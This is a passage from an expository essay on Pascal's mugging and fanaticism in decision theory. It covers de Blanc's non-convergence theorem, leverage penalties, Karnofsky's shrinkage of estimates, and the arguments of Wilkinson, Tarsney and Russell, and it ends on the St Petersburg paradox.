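Under these assumptions, the sum that should give the expected utility of any untried input does not converge, so it never settles on a finite value. The proof is short:

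1. Take the first *j* programs on a list of all programs, and let *B*(*j*) be the largest output that any of them gives for the input in question. As *j* increases, *B*(*j*) overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each *j*, there is a rule that fits all the evidence so far and then produces an outcome whose utility is at least *B*(*j*) in size. Because the probabilities have a computable floor, 1 divided by this rule's probability has a computable ceiling.
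3. *B*(*j*) therefore exceeds that ceiling infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

It follows that an agent with a computable utility function gets convergent sums if and only if the function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the argument to agents who act and observe repeatedly. If utility has no upper or lower bound, every policy has an undefined expected utility. Such an agent has no reason to pay the mugger or to refuse him, or to prefer eating lunch to starving. This is true before any mugger appears, because her hypotheses already include the rules that make her expected utilities undefined.

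De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest solution. An agent could also consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no program can compute. He most doubts his own assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which he compares to caring about your perceptions of your family rather than about your family. The 2009 theorem does not cover someone who cares about lives she will never observe, although de Blanc thinks it may extend to some such cases.

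### The chance of mattering to so many people

In a comment on the 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested basing the penalty on how many people the listener could affect. If one decision determines the fate of *N* people, very few of them can be the person who makes it. So before looking at any evidence, the listener should put the chance that she is that person at roughly 1/*N*. A promise of *N* lives then has an expected value of about *N* × 1/*N*, or one life, however large *N* is. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty.

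The penalty is too weak by itself. One expected life for five dollars can still look like a good bargain to someone who knows of no better use for the money, and the sum over all possible values of *N* still does not converge. Yudkowsky therefore combines this penalty with the complexity penalty, and he thinks the sums should converge with both. If they do, the combined prior must lack the computable floor that de Blanc's theorem requires.

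The more serious problem is that the penalty can make a person unable to learn from evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a listener who tells the mugger that his story has a probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the universe. She is still sure that he won't save a googolplex of people, because she would need about a googol bits of evidence to change her mind, more than any human brain can take in. Under the penalty, it is always more likely that her neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced the whole scene than that he is telling the truth.

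A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. But the equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and that people alive now could prevent this by destroying themselves. So she must reject the equations too. This case seems more damaging than the torn sky, because a civilization that reasoned this way could throw away a vast future by refusing to believe well-tested science.

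Yudkowsky found a partial answer. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest then rises from 1/*N* to a billion divided by *N*, and the expected number of lives saved from one to a billion. The listener pays, and she would have paid even if he had promised far more or far fewer lives, because only the strength of the evidence matters. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever, since she hands over the money while almost certain that the man is lying. He says that if the sky did open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again. That seems sensible, but he has no exact rule for when to do it, and he calls the problem wide open.

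The penalty still allows someone to believe in large stakes of a more ordinary kind. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those humans is around one in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks a person can get by looking around the room.

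### Adjusting estimates that seem too good

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction that would apply to any rough estimate, including a mugger's. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he begins by pointing out that three restaurant reviews averaging 5 stars are weaker evidence of a good meal than 200 averaging 4.75. A beer-rating website accounted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's score, each at the site's average, which was then 3.66. With that formula, the restaurant with 200 reviews would score 4.70 and the one with three would score 3.97.

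Karnofsky treats a charity's claims, or a mugger's, in the same way:

1. Suppose experience suggests that the values of one's possible actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Someone estimates that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*. Its error therefore has a standard deviation of *X*.
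3. The adjusted value is an average of 0 and *X*, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The weights are 1 and 1/*X*², which gives (1/*X*) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²), or *X*/(*X*² + 1).

This is highest, at one half, when *X* is 1. For larger claims it falls and is soon close to 1/*X*. If this is right, a mugger weakens his case by promising more, and a threat to harm a hundred people should carry less weight than a threat to harm one.

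The result depends on the prior being a bell curve, as well as on the size of the error. A normal prior has very light tails, meaning it gives extreme values almost no probability. An action has a chance of less than one in 10²³ of being worth ten standard deviations or more. Suppose instead that an action has a 1/√*x* chance of being worth more than *x*, for any *x* above 1, and that the estimate is as rough as before.

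| Claimed value *X* | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | about 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 210 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | about 2,100 |

The heavy-tailed prior still shrinks every claim a great deal, but larger claims now have a higher value after shrinking. When a claim is 100 times larger, the prior chance of a value that high is only 10 times smaller, so the mugger can always win by promising more. Karnofsky notes that his method can also use the logarithms of the values, but this can bring the problem back. If the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, a claim of a trillion shrinks to about four million, and a larger claim would still have a higher value after shrinking.

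When two sources of information disagree this badly, heavy-tailed statistical models usually favour the source with the lightest tails, as Desgagné (2015) explains in *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions*. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on errors in the reward signals used to train AI systems, describes the case most favourable to Karnofsky. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value falls back to its ordinary average as one selects more and more extreme estimates.

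A mugger's claims have heavy-tailed errors, since he can easily add another arrow to his number. But a complexity prior also gives the true values an extremely heavy tail, because it treats 3↑↑↑3 lives as a fairly simple possibility. So Karnofsky's adjustment protects only people who already reject such a prior. Karnofsky rejects it based on life experience, which is good evidence about muggers but much weaker evidence about new technologies or the distant future. A society that assumed the value of every project followed a bell curve would also dismiss the rare project that was ten standard deviations better than the rest.

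Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, considers errors in Pascal's estimate of the probability that a mugger is honest. Suppose half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The average chance is about one in 2 × 10¹⁶. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and each mugger hears his guess and promises enough happy days for an apparent return of 50%. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is worth only about 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 days. Allowing for his own errors therefore leads Pascal to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. More realistic models can justify a larger discount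 for error, but the discount is always finite, so a big enough promise would still justify paying.

One response is to be certain that the mugger is lying. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing to pay, but concedes that a prior that penalizes large payoffs can still favour some long shots.

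### Promises that might cancel out

Several readers of *Pascal's Mugging* thought the probabilities should cancel, because the man might be just as likely to kill all those people if he gets five dollars as if he doesn't. Hiller and Hasan defend a more careful version, modelled on the traditional objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. In their story, a stranger asks Pascal how he knows that the other people in the alley are working with the mugger and not against him. For every being who would reward Pascal for paying, there may be an unmentioned one who would reward him just as well for refusing. Pascal may then ignore the mugger's offer, as long as the unmentioned rewards really are symmetrical with it.

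With stakes this large, however, the symmetry would have to be perfect. Suppose paying has a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving a googol lives, and refusing has a chance smaller by one part in a trillion. That difference of 10⁻³² is still worth 10⁶⁸ lives in expectation. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the probabilities should match so precisely, since a man must be at least slightly more or less likely to promise to save people if he means to save them than if he means to harm them. One reader of the original post argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that someone who opens with an outrageous lie for profit should not be grouped with ordinary people who make promises.

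The second reader may be right, and paying may even make the bad outcome slightly more likely. But a fanatic would still have a problem, because her reason for refusing would be as flimsy as the one for paying. A slightly different guess about magicians' motives would reverse her decision.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a similar point without magic. A man in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal's that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine laboratory open and so prevent human extinction. The descendant gives the story a probability of one in a quadrillion. Ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He then allows for a 99% chance that humanity will die out early anyway, which reduces the figure to a tenth of a life.

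The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes affects the risk of human extinction. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can invent an equally good story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make a future leader more aggressive. The mugger agrees, but points out that the two stories are not equally likely. Because even the smallest difference matters to an expected-value maximizer, Pascal has to choose where to buy groceries based on how each shop affects humanity's survival.

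### The mugger and the warlord

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that someone can accept fanaticism without having to pay the mugger, though philosophers usually assume otherwise. Suppose two requests for pocket change have the same expected value. In one, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man without a second thought, but he thinks any minimally considerate person would accept the warlord's terms.

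He explains the difference by what would have to be true for each bet to pay off. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but like ten heads in a row, it wouldn't change anyone's understanding of how the world works. Magic between dimensions would overturn nearly everything we think we know.

Kaczmarek first considers ignoring any possibility that is far enough from our best picture of the world, but physicists are divided between pictures that differ enormously. If someone gives equal credence to two theories of quantum gravity, and a device in her garage would destroy the world if one of them is true, she can't ignore that possibility just because it is absurd on the other theory. He settles on a rule that lets an agent ignore an outcome only if the theories that allow it together get a tiny share of her credence.

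Under this rule, the mugger cannot make up for an implausible story by promising more. But resisting muggers does not require rejecting fanaticism. A fanatic who follows the rule can refuse the mugger and still stake a good future for all of humanity on correctly calling 333 coin tosses, a chance of less than one in a googol, if the prize is large enough and involves nothing outlandish.

Kaczmarek admits to some weaknesses. The warlord may be lying too. And because the rule permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require it, someone offered two equally unlikely magical bets could choose the one with half the prize, which is plainly irrational. Forbidding such bets would solve this, but he is reluctant to do so because magic might be real. The rule also needs a credence cut-off below which a theory counts as negligible, and it could lead a society to ignore a true theory that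 few people yet take seriously. That danger is milder than the one facing Yudkowsky's physicist, because a society following Kaczmarek's rule can still change its mind when good evidence arrives.

### When the claimant chooses the prize

Unlike a lottery or a natural hazard, a mugger chooses the payoff he promises, and he gains if his victim believes him. Once he knows the probability she assigns to his story, he can work out the smallest promise that will get her to pay. The size of his promise is therefore evidence of how she makes decisions rather than of what he can deliver.

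This makes it easy to rob the same victim again. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people who maximize unbounded expected utility, and that he will lose his wallet again the next day. Pascal is delighted, because each robbery has a large expected profit. Planning ahead doesn't help him, because if he thinks every offer he might accept tomorrow is a good one, he will also think it a good plan to accept them all. A civilization that gave each such claimant 1% of its remaining wealth would have less than 5% left after 300 claims, even though it would have judged each payment a net gain in expected value.

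Paying one claimant encourages others, which gives most people an excellent reason to refuse on principle, but it doesn't defeat the civilization's expected-value calculation. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that if anyone could control him with a few big numbers, word would get around and no acceptable outcomes would be left. Suppose the civilization's reputation attracts a million extra liars for every honest magician. It should then lower its probability for each claimant by a factor of a million, but each claimant can make up for this by adding six zeros to his promise. If the harm from encouraging muggers is finite, a large enough promise outweighs that too. The civilization is safe only if its probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises grow, and it needs a reason to think they should.

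This weakness can do damage even when nobody lies. GiveWell points out that if donors followed the highest estimate, charities would have a strong incentive to announce ambitious programmes and disclose as little as possible about their results. It would also be hard to justify checking whether a project works. Suppose a society is spending heavily on an attempt to control the weather, and it estimates that the benefits far exceed those of anything else it could do. Someone proposes an expensive study of whether the attempt has any effect. Even if the study showed that the money was wasted, it would only free that money for projects that look trivial by comparison, so the society may calculate that it does better to skip the study and keep paying for the attempt.

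## Dyson's wager and the case for accepting fanaticism

Pascal can suspect that the mugger is lying and that the size of the promise is part of the trick. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a long shot that involves no trickster. A donor has $2,000 to give away. She can give it to a charity that distributes bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to a research project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

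The project studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested this use in 1981. He had argued earlier that a computer that hibernated periodically could run forever on a finite amount of energy if the universe had the right structure. Such a computer could run human minds living blissful lives without end. Our universe probably lacks that structure, but nobody can be sure. So this donation has some chance above zero, perhaps one in a googol, of creating infinitely many blissful lives.

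Wilkinson admits to sharing the intuition that the donor should buy the bednets. But the research has the higher expected value, and that would still be true if its payoff were finite but large enough.

Giving up more lives does not change the ranking. Wilkinson supposes that the malaria money would save a billion people instead of one. We can also imagine a civilization that could save a billion lives over the next century by keeping its hospitals, farms and flood defences running, or could put the same labour and materials into positronium physics. An infinite payoff would justify the transfer at any probability above zero, and a finite one would justify it at one in a googol if it exceeded 10¹⁰⁹ lives. A billion people would then die of ordinary causes, and nobody alive would learn whether the research had worked, because positronium will become common only in the far future.

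The few philosophers who accept such verdicts mostly do so because expected value theory implies them. Wilkinson wants to show that people who reject that theory should accept these verdicts too.

### Distrusting the first reaction

Wilkinson distrusts the intuition against such gambles because of experiments. In one, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free operation. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that is wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that is wrong one time in a million.

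This is good evidence that people handle small probabilities badly, but weaker evidence about the wager, because most people who reconsider the 1% risk see their mistake, whereas Barrett finds that reconsidering fanaticism makes it look worse.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and will never face enough long shots for the results to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this may matter for choices about one's own life. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if all of them maximize expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually yield benefits. That reply works only if the gambles succeed or fail independently. In Dyson's wager, much of the doubt concerns the structure of the universe, which is the same for every donor. If the universe lacks the structure they need, all the donations fail together.

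### Doubling the stakes and shaving the odds

The devil's chain of small trades is one argument for fanaticism that does not assume expected value. Wilkinson thinks a critic could resist it by saying one of the trades is bad, and offers a dilemma that is harder to escape. The dilemma uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number.

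Someone who rejects fanaticism will refuse to trade some sure gain for some small chance of a prize, however large the prize. The dilemma depends on what she would do if the sure gain were smaller.

She might gamble when fewer lives are at stake. Suppose her utility for saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1,000), the same bounded curve under which the dying woman refused the devil's seventh trade. She prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people (a utility of 0.005) to saving one person for certain (about 0.001). If we multiply both payoffs by 1,000, her preference reverses, even though the probabilities and the ratio of the payoffs are unchanged. She now prefers saving 1,000 people for certain (0.5) to a 1% chance of saving a million (just under 0.01).

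Someone who rejects fanaticism might instead refuse to give up any certain gain, however small, for a small enough chance of a larger one. Wilkinson shows that if she also keeps Scale Independence, then somewhere between that small probability and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one is better than any gain at the higher one. Suppose she ignores everything less likely than one in a million. She then ranks a 1.001-in-a-million chance of sparing someone a headache above a 0.999-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people. A fanatic also treats a tiny probability very differently from zero, but Wilkinson regards the step from impossible to possible as a difference in kind.

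The case for Scale Independence is less secure. Wilkinson argues that the size of the stakes should not matter, since each extra life is worth as much as the last, but the woman with bounded utility can accept that without her utility rising in proportion to the number of lives. Wilkinson also argues that the total view of value has no natural zero or unit, so nothing in it could explain why her attitude changes. She can reply that the number of lives at stake is the same whatever scale we use to measure their value. Wilkinson would call this an unjustified complication of the theory, which is a fair complaint but hardly shows that her position is absurd.

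### What happened in ancient Egypt

In the next objection, Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a problem similar to one in population ethics. If the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing, then whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they count towards the average. Most philosophers find this absurd.

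It is most severe for people with bounded utility. The woman above prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to a 55% chance of saving 5,000. If she counts all the good lives ever lived and then learns of another 10,000 in ancient Egypt, she switches to the gamble, because she is now on a flatter part of her utility curve. To avoid this, she would have to accept what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome never changes their ranking.

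Even then, her uncertainty about Egypt can matter. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a proof that needs only finitely many outcomes. The table applies it to a small case in which today's choice has no effect on Egypt. Each entry is a number of good lives.

| | State 1 (40%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
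| Extra lives in ancient Egypt | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe bet plus Egypt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Long shot plus Egypt | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A cautious person looking only at the first two rows might choose the safe bet. With Egypt included, both options guarantee at least one life, but the long shot has a 70% chance of at least two, compared with 60% for the safe bet, and a 40% chance of three, compared with 30%. The long shot therefore stochastically dominates the safe bet. If Egypt should make no difference to her choice, she should also prefer the long shot without Egypt.

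The same construction works at any odds, not just for a gamble with a 40% chance of success, which few people would object to. For a one-in-a-million long shot, we divide the remaining probability equally among a million other states, put 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million extra Egyptians in them, and set the prize at 1,000,001 lives. The long shot dominates again, so anyone who respects dominance and thinks that Egypt never matters must be a fanatic.

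The table has one artificial feature, which is that the facts about Egypt are tied to the result of today's bet. Wilkinson's own version does without this:

1. Let *B* be the value of what happened in ancient Egypt, which could be positive or negative and has nothing to do with the bet. The safe bet adds one life, and the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of adding an enormous number.
2. Pick any total value *u*. If the long shot loses, the safe bet does better at reaching *u* only when *B* falls in the narrow band between *u* − 1 and *u*.
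3. If the long shot wins, it reaches *u* even when *B* is far too low for the safe bet to do so, provided that the prize is big enough.
4. Suppose *B* is so uncertain that the narrow band never holds more than a millionth of the total probability that *B* is below *u*. Then the long shot stochastically dominates the safe bet.

An ordinary bell curve cannot meet the condition in step 4, because its lower tail thins out too quickly. Some curves with heavier tails can if they are wide enough, which in this example means a scale (a measure of width) of at least a million lives.

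### What happened in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson considers the last objection the most serious. The Indus Valley civilization flourished between about 3300 and 1300 BCE, and archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt. Suppose *B* is the value of what happened there, and someone who rejects fanaticism accepts Background Independence. Her uncertainty about *B* is so great today that dominance requires her to rank the long shot above the safe bet.

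She could instead spend years studying the Indus Valley until she knew the true value of *B*. Background Independence implies that, whatever she discovered, she would then no longer think the long shot was better. She already knows this, yet she is not allowed to adopt that view now.

This would be a strange way for a civilization to set policy. A government might move its hospital budget into positronium research because its historians were very uncertain about the Bronze Age, even though it knew that it would stop preferring the research once they resolved their uncertainty, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is less absurd.

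### From many separate gains to one enormous gain

Tarsney gives an argument based on a principle called Anteriority, according to which two prospects are equally good if they give every possible individual the same chances of the same kinds of life, including the same chance of never existing. The rationale is that individuals are what matter, and no individual would have any reason to prefer one prospect to the other.

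The argument also assumes transitivity and two other principles. The first is that one prospect is better than another if its worst outcome is better than the other's best. The second is that adding enough happy people can make up for any bad outcome. Suppose that humanity can guarantee a good future for ten billion people, and that a trillion extra happy people would more than make up for losing it.

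1. Imagine a million groups of possible people, with a trillion in each, and a fair draw of one number from one to a million. In the *spread-out* option, the ten billion lose their good future, and the group whose number comes up is created. Every outcome contains a trillion extra happy people, so this option is better than the safe bet.
2. In the *bunched* option, the ten billion again lose their good future. If number one comes up, all the groups are created, which makes 10¹⁸ extra people. If any other number comes up, none are.
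3. Each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of a happy life in both options, and the ten billion fare equally badly in both. By Anteriority, the options are equally good.
4. The bunched option is therefore better than the safe bet, although it has a 99.9999% chance of ruining ten billion people's future and creating nobody.

With a googol groups instead of a million, the odds match those in Dyson's wager. No step uses expected value. Some philosophers would reject the first step because they think populations of different sizes are never comparable, or that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering. But many theories of value allow this step, including some on which each additional person adds less value than the last.

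The third step matters most. It combines a million separate gains, one of which is sure to happen, into a single possibility. A civilization that wanted to be reasonably sure of having some good future would care a great deal about this change. Anteriority rules this concern out, because under it only each person's own chances matter, not whether everyone wins or loses together.

### Contradictions among the premises

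All three arguments have trouble with prospects that have infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and creates 2 good lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible payoff is finite, but there is no largest one.

The natural principle behind the Egyptology objection is Separability, which means that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes their ranking. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance. The proof adapts earlier work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Goodsell applied to population ethics. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, sets out a short version:

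1. Toss one extra coin. Prospect *H* is to play the game if this coin lands heads and get nothing otherwise. Prospect *T* is to play the game if it lands tails and get nothing otherwise. They offer the same chances of the same payoffs, so they are equally good.
2. Now add *H* to each of them, as something that happens in a distant galaxy. *H* plus *H* pays double if the extra coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. *T* plus *H* pays the ordinary amount either way.

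| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* plus *H* | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| *T* plus *H* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

3. *T* plus *H* dominates. Adding the same thing to two equally good prospects has made one of them better, which Separability forbids.

Russell finds dominance much harder to give up than Separability. If we give up Separability instead, distant events that we cannot affect sometimes matter to our choices, and our strong intuition that what happened in ancient Egypt is irrelevant to them is not entirely reliable.

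The Indology objection is weaker, because Russell can raise it against fanatics too. Fanaticism implies that some games, like the coin game, are better than any of their own possible payoffs. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent games of this kind, and the second has slightly better prizes. By dominance, the second game is better. But its payoff will be finite, and once she knows the amount, she will wish she had the first game instead. So she, too, refuses a ranking that she knows she would adopt if she learned more. Such games also make fanatics vulnerable to money pumps.

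Tarsney finds a similar contradiction in the argument from Anteriority. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and consider a prospect that we can call Bright:

- The members of the first group have good lives if heads comes on the first toss, and bad lives if it comes later.
- The second group exists only if the first toss lands tails. Its members have good lives if heads comes on the second toss, and bad lives if it comes later.
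- Later groups follow the same pattern, and each is large enough for its good lives to outweigh the bad lives of all the groups before it.

Every possible outcome of Bright is better than adding nobody. Grim swaps the good and bad lives throughout. If each group is also large enough for its bad lives in Grim to outweigh the earlier groups' good ones, every outcome of Grim is worse than adding nobody, so Bright is clearly better. But each person has the same chance of existing in both, and anyone who exists has an even chance of a good life in either, so Anteriority implies that Bright and Grim are equally good.

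### The Great Escape

A defender of Anteriority could say that it holds only for finitely many outcomes. Tarsney thinks it fails there too, and gives an example called the Great Escape. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity can survive only by sending a few people to another star, and has the resources to build only one of two spacecraft. Which design will work depends on which of two equally likely physical theories is true. Under Theory 1, the universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations, though we will never meet them. Under Theory 2, it is much smaller, and humans are probably the only intelligent life in it.

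| | Theory 1 is true (50%) | Theory 2 is true (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Build Design 1 | Humans survive, and so do others | No intelligent life remains |
| Build Design 2 | Humans die out, but others live on | Humans survive alone |

Each person's chances are the same whichever design humanity builds, so by Anteriority neither design is better. Tarsney thinks it is entirely reasonable to prefer Design 2, even with a small extra tax on everyone, because that design makes it very likely that intelligent life will continue somewhere. Someone who agrees has the same reason to prefer the spread-out option to the bunched one.

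A defender of Anteriority can answer that an empty universe is bad for nobody, so the tax would make everyone poorer for no one's benefit. Tarsney has a deeper doubt about the principle's use of possible people. To say that someone has the same chance of a happy life in the spread-out and bunched options, we have to say that a person who would exist if number one came up is the same person as one who would exist if number two came up. Tarsney doubts that there are any morally significant facts about such identities.

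The Great Escape also gives a reason to doubt the Egyptology objection. Anyone who prefers Design 2 is letting the choice of spacecraft depend on civilizations that we cannot affect or even detect. If that is reasonable, it is not always absurd for remote events to matter.

### Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson accepts that Separability is false in general. He finds it unsatisfactory to keep the principle only for backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, because today's choices could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the coin game. Even someone certain that the value of ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000 would have infinitely many possible values to consider, so the restricted principle would not apply.

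Wilkinson proposes instead that Separability holds whenever the background is statistically independent of the options. This avoids the contradiction, since *H* is not independent of itself. It also rules out the argument from the small table, where Egypt and the bet were linked. But the argument from a widely uncertain, independent *B* still works, so fanaticism still follows. As far as Wilkinson can tell, the new premises are consistent with each other. The Great Escape is not a counterexample to the new principle, because the same theory determines both which spacecraft works and whether there are other civilizations.

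Wilkinson still needs a reason that supports the weaker principle without also supporting the stronger one, and finds it in a limited version of the sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, in the form Wilkinson considers, an option is better overall if it is better whatever the answer to some question turns out to be. The pair of coin games shows that a fanatic cannot accept this when the question has infinitely many possible answers. Wilkinson therefore limits it to questions whose answers all leave the agent with the same choice, except that every payoff moves up or down by the same amount. Learning about Egypt meets this condition, because whatever the agent learns, she is still choosing between one extra life for certain and a tiny chance of a great many. Learning what one of the coin games pays does not meet it, because each answer gives her a different sum to compare with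 the other game.

This principled distinction answers the charge that the restriction is arbitrary, but the repaired premises prove far more than fanaticism. The argument works for any two options with different expected values, so together with dominance it yields nearly everything in expected value theory. For example, it implies that a 50.1% chance of saving 20 people is better than saving 10 for certain. Wilkinson acknowledges this, and therefore declines to defend the weaker principle by appealing to ordinary intuitions about risk. Anyone who thinks some caution is reasonable when lives are at stake thus has grounds to reject the repaired principle even before considering tiny probabilities.

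### How much survives in finite cases

If we restrict the premises to finitely many outcomes, the contradictions disappear and the arguments remain valid. Ranking finite prospects by the expected number of good lives satisfies all the restricted principles. So someone who rejects fanaticism still has to accept something odd, either that unaffected events can change what she should do or that it matters whether people's fortunes rise and fall together. She may not mind the second if she prefers Design 2.

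Russell also shows that the trouble can arise without finite uncertainty about the background. Anyone who accepts Background Independence, dominance and a finite version of the sure-thing principle must be fanatical about gains or about harms, given some assumptions about how losses in one place can be made up elsewhere and which outcomes are comparable. Russell illustrates this with the utility function −2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of happy lives. It never rises above zero, so it avoids fanaticism about gains, and adding known lives in Egypt never changes its rankings. But if we extend it to unhappy lives by letting *n* be negative, it falls without limit. Someone who used it would accept ten miserable lives for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of thirty. A civilization with these preferences would not gamble its future on positronium, but it might give up that future to avoid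 a remote chance of disaster.

The restriction does much more to weaken the reasons for believing the premises. People think that what happened in Egypt is irrelevant because nobody can change it, and that reason applies however many things might have happened there. Russell asks what could justify the finite principle without also justifying the general one that leads to contradiction, and leaves the question open.

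Someone who rejects fanaticism can even keep Separability without restriction. In one of Russell's models, the utility of a world is the sum of two bounded amounts, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away. Distant events then never affect her choices about nearby ones, and learning more never predictably changes her mind. However, each region can become nearly saturated with value, so no number of extra happy lives in a distant galaxy could make up for a large enough loss here. This is strange, but fanaticism also has strange implications, such as games that are better than any of their possible outcomes.

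The finite arguments therefore show that rejecting fanaticism has real drawbacks, but not that they are worse than the drawbacks of accepting it. A civilization would have to be more confident in a principle it had already restricted to avoid a contradiction than in its judgement that it should not let a billion people die for a one-in-a-googol chance, before it closed its hospitals for positronium research.

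## The St Petersburg game and Pascal's wager, two gambles of infinite value

The coin game that poses a problem for the arguments for fanaticism is a version of the St Petersburg game, a puzzle from the early eighteenth century. Every prize is finite, but the game's expected value is infinite. In Pascal's wager, which is older, the prize itself is infinite. A fanatic has to prefer even a tiny chance of playing the St Petersburg game, or of winning Pascal's prize, to any finite good, including a long and happy future for everyone.

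According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 with a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728 by using a coin. It takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published a solution ten years later. In Daniel Bernoulli's version, Peter pays Paul one ducat if the first heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Paul's expected winnings are:

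(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

This sum grows without limit, so someone who maximizes expected money should pay any price to play. Yet Paul has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than two ducats, and Nicolaus observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty.

### Bernoulli's answer and Menger's larger prizes

Daniel Bernoulli answered that people should count the usefulness of money, not its amount. He supposed that the utility of a small gain is proportional to the gain divided by the person's wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The game is then worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about four to someone with 100 ducats, and about six to someone with 1,000. By the same formula, a player would need almost 300 billion ducats before it made sense to pay twenty.

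Bernoulli's theory also explains ordinary prudence. He considered a merchant with 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats overseas, on a route where one ship in ten sinks. Under the theory, the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they all travel in one ship, and 7,033 if he splits them between two. Bernoulli concluded that "a man who risks his entire fortune acts like a simpleton", however much he might win.

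Cramer had already suggested two similar answers. In one, any amount above 2²⁴ ducats (about 17 million) is no more useful than 2²⁴, so the game is worth only 13 ducats. In the other, utility is the square root of the amount, and the game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger showed that most such answers work only because the prizes are too small. If utility is the logarithm of the prize to base 10, Peter can offer 10² ducats for heads on the first toss, 10⁴ on the second, 10⁸ on the third, and so on. These prizes have utilities of 2, 4 and 8, so each possible result again adds one unit, and the expected utility is infinite. For the square-root player, prizes of 4, 16 and 64 ducats have the same effect. If utility has no upper limit, then for every *n* some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, so Peter can restore the paradox. Only a ceiling on utility, like Cramer's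 first suggestion, prevents this, which is one reason bounded utility became the orthodox answer.

### A game better than anything it can pay

Menger's argument assumes that the player maximizes expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to a similar game without that assumption:

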